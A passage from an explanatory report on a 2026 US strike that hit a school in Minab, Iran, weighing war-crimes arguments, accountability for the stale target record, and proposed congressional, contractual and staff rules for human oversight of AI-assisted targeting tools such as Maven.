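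The finding does not bind any state. "Reasonable grounds to believe" is a standard for investigators, well below the proof beyond reasonable doubt that a criminal court needs. The mission also had limited evidence. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) reproduces a paragraph in which the mission noted that the United States had not answered the mission's requests for information or fully published its own inquiry. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that prosecutors could still use the mission's work later.

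The US government responded by attacking the Human Rights Council. White House spokesperson Anna Kelly accused it of "spouting unserious nonsense for decades" and said only Iran's government had committed war crimes in the conflict. The State Department said the United States had withdrawn from the council and gave the findings no credibility. Hegseth has said the US military would "never target civilian targets", and Trump said in June that nobody had attacked the school on purpose. The mission did not allege that the attack was deliberate, so even if both statements are true, they do not answer its charge of recklessness.

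### When does a mistake become a war crime?

In March, Just Security reached a different conclusion from the mission on much the same facts. It considered the strike hard to defend under the duty of precaution but probably not a war crime. Its analysis relies mainly on the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, which generally requires intent and knowledge, not just negligence. Nobody in the chain appeared to know that the building was a school.

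The clinic example shows where the two views part.

| What the commander did | Breach of the duty to verify? | War crime? |
|---|---|---|
| Checked recent images and other sources, but the clinic had opened the day before | No | No |
| Had time to check but never thought of it | Yes | No, because this is negligence |
| Knew of a substantial risk that the site was civilian and struck anyway | Yes | Disputed: the UN mission's reasoning says yes, Just Security's reading of the Rome Statute says no |
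| Knew that it was a clinic with no military use | Yes | Yes |

The first row describes an honest and reasonable mistake. In the US view, as Just Security describes it, a reasonable belief held in good faith makes such an attack lawful. Others hold that an attack on a civilian building breaches the principle of distinction whatever the attacker believed, though they agree that the commander is not a criminal. In the second row, the belief is honest but unreasonable, so good faith does not make the strike lawful.

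There is some precedent for treating recklessness as enough. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held, in the trial of General Stanislav Galić over the siege of Sarajevo, that a "wilful" attack on civilians could include a reckless one. But his forces shelled and sniped at the city for many months, so the case is very different from a single strike based on a wrong file.

Whether commanders were reckless in the Minab strike therefore depends on what they knew. In July, CNN's sources said commanders had overridden alerts about old records for "expediency". Just Security, writing before that report, acknowledged that a specific warning could change its view of command responsibility. The alerts make recklessness more plausible, but they did not warn about the school specifically.

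Suppose 300 of 1,000 targets carry such an alert, and commanders believe about one old record in a hundred is wrong. The risk for each building is 1 percent, which few people would call substantial, but the commanders should expect about three wrong strikes across all 300. Criminal courts usually examine one attack at a time, so it is uncertain whether a commander who expects some errors, without knowing where, is reckless about a particular school. Faster targeting makes this question more pressing because one person can approve hundreds of small risks in a day.

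The mission's choice of crime is also open to question. People usually call an attack indiscriminate when the attacker does not aim at a specific military target, as when artillery shells a whole district. At Minab, by the mission's own account, officers aimed at one building and hit it. The mission can reply that the attack was not properly directed at a military target because nobody had established that the building was military. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make a convincing case. A critic in Opinio Juris finds its war-crimes analysis unconvincing, but has no doubt that the United States, Israel and Iran have all committed war crimes in this conflict.

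The evidence that could settle the matter is in the unpublished US inquiry. Trumbull (2026) argues more generally in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict* that this body of law cannot provide the clarity the public wants right after an attack that kills civilians.

### Who answers for an error?

An international trial is unlikely. Heidi Matthews, a law professor at York University in Canada, sees very good reason to believe that the strike was a war crime. But she told the Tehran Times, an Iranian newspaper, that the International Criminal Court is not currently an option because neither the United States nor Iran has joined it (*AI is shortening the “kill chain” in Iran war*). The Trump administration has also imposed sanctions on the court's officials (O'Brien, 2026, *Six months into the US‑Iran war, will there be any accountability*).

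According to Just Security, the most realistic charge against a commander in the United States is dereliction of duty, under Article 92 of the military's criminal code. A prosecutor would have to prove that the officer had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and failed to perform it, even if only through negligence. The prosecutor would not have to prove that the officer meant to hit a school. The federal War Crimes Act is harder to use because it excludes collateral damage and lawful attacks. It also lets the secretary of defense advise on whether to prosecute, so Hegseth could advise on a case about his own department's error.

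The same charge could apply to an analyst in uniform, but Just Security notes that Article 92 does not cover civilians, and intelligence agencies employ many civilians. A prosecutor would also have to show whose job it was to correct the label, and even people familiar with the target were unsure which agency maintained the record.

The state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty. According to Just Security, a credible allegation obliges a government to investigate, even if it hasn't admitted fault. Just Security also says the law requires the investigation to be public, but the rules it cites are about investigating and prosecuting, so the duty to publish is less certain. The UN mission called for full compensation for the victims, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). Washington has paid before without accepting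 legal liability. In 1996 it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed when the Vincennes shot down their airliner.

Suppliers are the hardest to hold responsible. Just Security warns that a tool like Maven may have "laundered" the old error into the strike package by making it look like the result of analysis, but insists that people cannot delegate the legal duty of verification to an algorithm, so that duty stays with the military. Relatives of passengers on the Iranian airliner also sued the companies that had built the AEGIS system, claiming that its design was defective. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court rejected the claim, ruling that in wartime neither the government nor its suppliers owe a duty of care to the people US forces attack. Under that precedent, families in Minab would have little chance of winning a case against Palantir in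 a US court, even if they could prove that Maven was defective.

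## Which proposals would protect human judgement, and would they have worked at Minab?

Current US rules let commanders decide how to verify a target. Members of Congress, campaigners and diplomats have proposed tighter rules, and most of the proposals in Congress protect a person's authority to approve or refuse a strike. At Minab, people had that authority and approved a strike on a school because the record listed it as a military site. Ordinary staff rules, such as a limit on how old intelligence can be or a mandatory new check of each building, would have been more likely to catch the error, but the bills include few of them.

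### What Congress might require

In May and June 2026, US senators introduced six bills on military AI. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares them and traces parts of them into the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027, the annual law that sets defence policy. The central provision in the Senate's version is section 1647, which covers autonomous weapons and AI used in targeting. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The section defines this as the ability to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate the use of force by the system", to ensure that its use is lawful, and to "understand the operational context of the weapon system".

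Officers at Central Command could already supervise and stop a strike. The words about operational context refer to the weapon system, not the target, so they may not require an officer to know that a building is a school. Senator Mark Kelly's bill, which comes closest to explaining the phrase, links understanding of that context to training and to the system's design and testing. The Pentagon could argue that an officer who had completed a course on Maven met the requirement, even if the record on the screen was false.

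The same section would have the Pentagon sort its systems into two risk tiers, each with its own level of human judgement. Operators would also learn to question or override a system's output. This training might have corrected some Central Command staff's belief that Maven checked for outdated records, but the evidence that training reduces over-trust is indirect.

A provision in Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill fits the facts at Minab more closely. It would require staff to pass uncertain or anomalous outputs to someone else for additional human review. If a record that nobody had checked for ten years counted as uncertain, the school's file would have qualified. But CNN's sources say that senior commanders approved the strikes despite alerts about old records, so sending the file to a more senior person would help only if that person had to do more than approve it.

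Senator Adam Schiff proposes tests with a realistic civilian presence, whichever purchasing route the Pentagon uses. That would close the gap that worried operational test office staff. A realistic test of Maven could have included a school with an outdated military label. If the staff taking part had wrongly expected a warning, the Pentagon would have learned of their mistake before the war.

Other provisions would have changed nothing at Minab. The Senate text prohibits AI from launching nuclear weapons, bans certain kinds of domestic surveillance, and bars autonomous weapons from using lethal force without appropriate human judgement. It takes these prohibitions from Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill but drops her waiver for autonomous weapons in extraordinary circumstances. The waiver would have required the Pentagon to show that a system's error rate was no higher than a trained operator's.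 Two of the prohibitions resemble the limits that Anthropic refused to give up, so Congress may settle by law part of the company's contract dispute with the Pentagon.

The House version is less detailed but covers more of target selection. Section 1524 would require the Pentagon to extend its directive on autonomous weapons to AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about force. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* adds that the committee's text names target development and operational planning. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine that this would be a "big change", because software such as Maven would come under rules that now apply to weapons. The Pentagon would still write those rules, and it could either require a recent check of every building or repeat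 that commanders are responsible.

The House bill also encourages speed. It would create a framework for rapidly deploying AI models, alongside a programme for reporting AI incidents, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*.

Just Security finds that none of the Senate bills systematically requires an assessment of the harm an AI system might do to civilians, or deals with the pace and scale of AI-assisted campaigns. The bills focus on the final decision to use force and include little on how targets get onto the list. The mistake at Minab entered the process years before that decision. Kelly's bill would establish the Pentagon's civilian-harm policy office in law, which might make it harder to abolish, but the reviewers missing in the Minab case were Central Command's.

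An existing law has the same limitation. Toh (2025), in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*, describes a section of the previous year's authorisation act that requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when it waives its directive on autonomous weapons. The directive does not appear to cover Maven, so the Pentagon would have needed no waiver to use the system at Minab and had nothing to report.

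### Where the defence bill stood in December 2026

The House passed its bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Eight days earlier, Senate Democrats had blocked debate on the Senate version, citing the war with Iran and the level of spending. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported in November that Democrats would control both chambers of the next Congress, and that outgoing Republicans were hurrying to pass their priorities first.

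On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took the first procedural step towards a large bill that would fund the government beyond 11 December and might include the defence act. "We're still negotiating," he said (Richman, 2026, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*). The main disagreement was over whether to stop funding the war, so the AI provisions could pass or fail for reasons that have little to do with AI. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, it lapses and members have to start again.

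Kelly's wording matters more if the Pentagon loosens its own directive, which President Trump ordered it to update in June. Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026) explains that the amendment would put the requirement for human oversight into law. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Tbilisi, told the journal that the executive can reinterpret, waive or quietly revise a directive without asking Congress. He supports the amendment but warns that it could preserve "the appearance of human control while the substance of it continues to erode".

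### The September hearing on human approval

Witnesses made a similar point to Congress on 16 September, warning that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The House human rights commission they addressed does not write the defence bill. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), lists witnesses from organisations including Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment. It specifically mentions decision-support systems, whereas much of the lobbying has concerned autonomous weapons. In June, for example, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged the armed services committees to guarantee that troops hold "final decision-making authority" over lethal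 autonomous weapons, but nobody at Minab had lost that authority.

If a signature doesn't prove control, a law needs other evidence. Hudson (2026) argues in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* that a person is not exercising independent judgement if she sees only the final recommendation, cannot inspect the data behind it and has only seconds to decide. An inspector could check these conditions by asking whether the reviewer opened the source file, whether she could see the date of the last image, and how many minutes she spent. Just Security also asks how much time, information and independence a reviewer needs, and finds no answer in the bills.

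### Terms the Pentagon could write into its contracts

The Pentagon could write some protections into its contracts without waiting for Congress. A contract for targeting software might require an independent test before fielding, a visible date on every record, a log of how each target moved through the system, and reports to the developer when something goes wrong.

An independent test would be most useful if the testers planted false records without telling the vendor or the staff which ones. Before Minab, such a test might have shown that Maven did not reliably flag contradictions between sources. Palantir reportedly added that function only after the strike. Testing might take days for a minor update and weeks for a new language model, which would be hard to fit into Hegseth's 30-day target unless the testers had prepared their cases in advance.

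A data-freshness clause would specify what the supplier's software must do with old information. The software might have to show when someone last checked a building, and keep it off the list of recommended targets if that date was missing or too old. This would take the computer almost no time, but staff would need time to work through the targets it held back. The clause would also settle whether Maven was supposed to look for stale data, which Palantir and some users evidently understood differently. It could have kept the school off the first day's recommendations, provided the recorded date came from a real check.

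Logs could have shortened the inquiry into the school strike, though they would not have prevented the strike. A useful log records which data the software used, which version of a model processed that data, what the model recommended, and what each reviewer opened. The Pentagon seems able to produce at least part of such a record. Just Security reports that its chief AI officer, in a sworn declaration for a lawsuit against xAI, stated that xAI's model Grok had contributed to Maven workflows behind "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours". If the Pentagon can count those targets, it can probably also find out which model, if any, handled the file on the school.

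The right to inspect logs depends partly on who owns the software, and accounts differ on who owns Maven. Toh writes that Palantir owns it and licenses it to the Army, whereas Terrill reported that the government owns the platform. The previous year's act required the intelligence agencies to draft model contract terms on rights to technical data, but Toh points out that the agencies do not have to use them.

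Incident reports would tell developers about failures on classified networks that they cannot access. Suppose a language model summarises a target file and leaves out the sentence saying that nobody has visited the site since 2015. An officer notices, and the Pentagon sends the developer an unclassified description of the omission. The developer can then check other versions of the model for the same fault. Both defence bills would have the Pentagon collect reports of AI failures, but collecting them does not ensure that they reach the company that can fix the model.

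It is also uncertain whether Minab would count as an AI incident. Just Security notes that most of the Senate proposals focus on technical failures, and few specifically require reports of civilian harm or of people relying too much on a system. If Maven processed a false record as Palantir designed it to, an engineer could fairly report that the software had worked. A better rule would require a report whenever software helped prepare a strike that killed civilians by mistake, whether or not the software malfunctioned.

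Tillipman calls the present American approach "regulation by contract" and considers it profoundly inadequate. A contract binds only its parties. When a model reaches officers through an integrator, as Claude did, the developer's contract with the integrator may grant different rights from the integrator's contract with the government. The government can also end a contract for its own convenience or direct changes to the work. The administration is cutting back the standard purchasing rules, so more depends on what each pair of negotiators agrees.

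This criticism is strongest where a contract determines whom the state may watch or kill, because the public has no say in the negotiations and may never see the text. It is weaker against a clause about dates and logs, since any buyer has to specify what a product should do. But officials who write such a clause can also remove it when it becomes inconvenient. Congress could make the clause harder to remove quickly by requiring it in every contract for targeting software, while leaving the technical details to the Pentagon.

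### Rules for the staff who choose targets

A commander could order stricter checks without new software. The table estimates the time they would take for 1,000 fixed targets. It assumes that recent images are available, that an ordinary check takes half an hour, and that half of the records are too old. The figures are illustrative and do not come from the Iran campaign.

| Rule | Effect on the school's file | Extra work |
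|---|---|---|
| No strike if nobody has inspected the building for a year | Staff would have had to look again or drop the target | About 250 staff-hours |
| Compulsory vetting of every deliberate target | Someone would have had to confirm that the description was current | About 500 staff-hours |
| Second check by an analyst who cannot see the target's label | The analyst would have had to say what the building looked like | About 170 staff-hours, at ten minutes each |
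| At most 24 targets per reviewer in a 12-hour shift | More time for the file, but no particular reason to doubt it | 42 reviewers to finish in one shift |
| Pause and outside inquiry after grave civilian harm | None before the strike | Days or weeks after a strike |

The age limit best addresses the Minab error, but staff reportedly missed the deadlines in existing recheck rules, and commanders overrode alerts about old records. A new limit would have to block each strike unless a named commander signed a reason for hitting that target. Ignoring every alert takes one decision and about a minute, but writing five hundred separate explanations would take days, so checking the buildings might be quicker.

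The limit also has to require checking how people use the building. An analyst could satisfy a badly written rule by confirming that the building is still at the right coordinates, which would leave the school on the target list.

Compulsory vetting takes more work because it covers every file, but it could catch a wrong label even in a record updated last month. It would have failed at Minab if the vetters had gone back to the same database for confirmation, as reviewers did before the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The rule should require vetters to check at least one source outside the database, such as a new image, a business listing or a person who knows the town.

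An analyst who cannot see a target's label cannot defer to it. At Minab, she would have seen a painted sports field and three public entrances, and would probably have called the site a school, or at least not a naval facility. Her disagreement with the file would then have stopped the target from going forward. This check is weaker for buildings that look alike from above. The Belgrade embassy had no markings visible in satellite images, and a clinic in a former barracks might have none either. In those cases, the analyst also needs to look up the address.

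These measures would partly restore what the military used to do. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (March 2026) notes that US forces had improved their targeting process in recent years by using several intelligence sources and teams that advised on the civilian environment. It also asks that nobody base a targeting decision solely on an AI recommendation. That rule would probably not have stopped the Minab strike, because officers could point to the target database and several human reviews.

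A limit on targets per reviewer protects the time needed for the other checks. Just Security cites a count by Airwars of 17,000 US and Israeli targets in 40 days, or 425 a day. Eighteen reviewers, each checking 24 targets a day, could have kept up with that average if every target had been a fixed site and recent images had been available. The first day would have required more than twice as many reviewers. The difficulty is finding enough qualified people.

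### A pause after grave civilian harm

Hudson borrows a stop rule from software engineering. Some companies set an "error budget", an agreed level of failure. If a service exceeds it, they release nothing new until engineers have found and fixed the cause. He proposes that credible evidence of grave civilian harm should lead to a temporary suspension of the AI system in comparable missions, an independent review of the data and approvals, and a public explanation of the system's role.

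The Minab strike came on the first day of the war, so this rule could not have prevented it, but the rule might have prevented a similar mistake later. The military knew almost at once that missiles had hit the school's site, so a pause in the first week could have let staff look for other schools and clinics labelled as military sites.

Suspending Maven alone would not have removed the danger, though, because staff would have gone back to older programs and printouts and used the same false records more slowly. A pause would do more good if it covered all strikes of the same kind as the failed one, in this case attacks on fixed sites that nobody had recently inspected. Crews could have continued to defend themselves against missile launchers while analysts worked through the list of sites.

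The trigger for a pause would need care, because belligerents exaggerate and sometimes invent civilian deaths, and an enemy that could stop a campaign with a false report would have good reason to make one. But the Pentagon took more than two weeks to admit its mistake in Kabul in 2021, so a pause that depended on the military's admission could come too late. An official outside the command could order a short pause based on satellite images and the military's own strike data, then lift it if the report proved false.

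The International Committee of the Red Cross makes a related, non-binding recommendation in a submission to the UN secretary-general. According to Hudson, it advises reviews after operations, and retesting or suspending an AI system when doubts arise about its reliability, safety or lawful use. Including lawful use matters because a system can work perfectly and still contribute to an unlawful strike.

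### International promises and treaty talks

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, a voluntary statement that covers decision support as well as weapons. One provision, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, urges states to train users well enough to make informed judgements and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". Nearly 60 countries had endorsed the declaration by October 2024, but China and Russia had not.

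Minab is a discouraging case for this approach, because the country that launched the declaration went to war with some staff who reportedly misunderstood what Maven checked. The declaration sets no number of training hours and no test that users must pass, and no outside body inspects what states do. Following it takes a military almost no time, so it gives the military little reason to change.

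The Netherlands held the first summit on responsible military AI in 2023, South Korea the second in 2024 and Spain the third in February 2026, a few weeks before the war with Iran. At the Spanish summit, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final declaration, but the United States and China did not. Such summits can spread good practice among the countries that sign, but the two largest military powers remain free to ignore what is agreed.

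The UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on AI in the military domain in December 2024, with Russia and North Korea voting against. The resolution isn't binding, and it affirms that existing international law applies to military AI, which nobody disputes in the Minab case. It is useful in practice because it gets governments to state their positions. The Red Cross submission that Hudson cites was part of that process.

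Talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons could in principle lead to binding rules. A group of government experts was due to report to a treaty review conference in 2026. The group works by consensus, so a single military power can block an agreement, and in late 2025 the United States and Russia voted against a General Assembly resolution that supported progress on the subject. The group's provisional text of May 2025 would have states "implement measures to detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". If that provision had applied to Maven, someone might have tested what staff expected from the software. But a treaty limited to autonomous weapons would not cover a program that recommends targets to a commander, so even a complete success in Geneva would not have changed the school's file.

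### The military's objections

Officers who oppose stricter rules worry most about losing tempo. Before a surprise attack, 21 analysts could complete the 250 hours of checking in one 12-hour shift. If the images are missing or the analysts are busy, most of the unchecked sites can wait. A few may be too dangerous to leave, such as a radar that guides missiles against incoming aircraft, and the commander could sign an exception for those. The rule would be a much greater burden for mobile targets, but an age limit measured in months doesn't apply to them anyway.

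Another worry is that Congress will freeze rules while the technology improves. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who supports oversight of AI targeting, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the challenge will be "loosening the restrictions in a timely fashion". Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, favours a general legal framework that leaves the Pentagon room to adapt, according to the magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*. Jack Shanahan, who once ran Project Maven, told the magazine that after 36 years in uniform he understood the instinct to say "leave us alone", but no longer thought a Pentagon policy was enough.

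Their positions are compatible if the statute sets the outcome and the Pentagon chooses the method. Congress could require someone to confirm the current use of every fixed target shortly before a strike. Today an analyst might do this with a satellite image and a web search, and in three years a program might do most of it in seconds. That law would not need to change, whereas one requiring a fixed number of minutes per target could soon be out of date.

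Supporters of rapid adoption also object that rivals will not be bound by the same limits. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch replies that the United States has an "ability to set the global agenda", and points to the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions (Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*). The landmine precedent has weakened, since Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave that treaty because of the threat from Russia.

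A state can keep its target list accurate without giving up any weapons. If the United States checks whether a barracks has become a school, Iran or China gains no military advantage, and the missile remains available for a real target. The objection that limits help adversaries is stronger against a cap on targets or a long pause, which could slow US forces in a war with an opponent that accepted neither. A commander could reasonably relax those rules when enemy missiles are in the air and keep them for a campaign that the United States starts.

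Some officers want to be able to rely on AI. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, said that troops "have to be very careful" with AI and need confidence that it will direct violence only where they intend, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*. These officers see checks that expose a tool's mistakes as part of making it usable.

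The objection that rules turn into box-ticking is harder to answer. Toh raises it about the previous year's act, whose criteria include general terms such as "efficacy" and "safety". Compulsory vetting could also become box-ticking. A tired analyst with forty files left could write "confirmed" under each one without opening an image, and the commander would still receive a complete set of signatures.

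Logs would show the crudest cases, such as forty confirmations in ten minutes. To catch the rest, the Pentagon could plant false entries in peacetime exercises, as airport inspectors send dummy weapons through scanners. If analysts approved eight of ten false entries, their commander would learn before a war that the check was not working, and could find out whether the analysts needed newer images, more time or different training.
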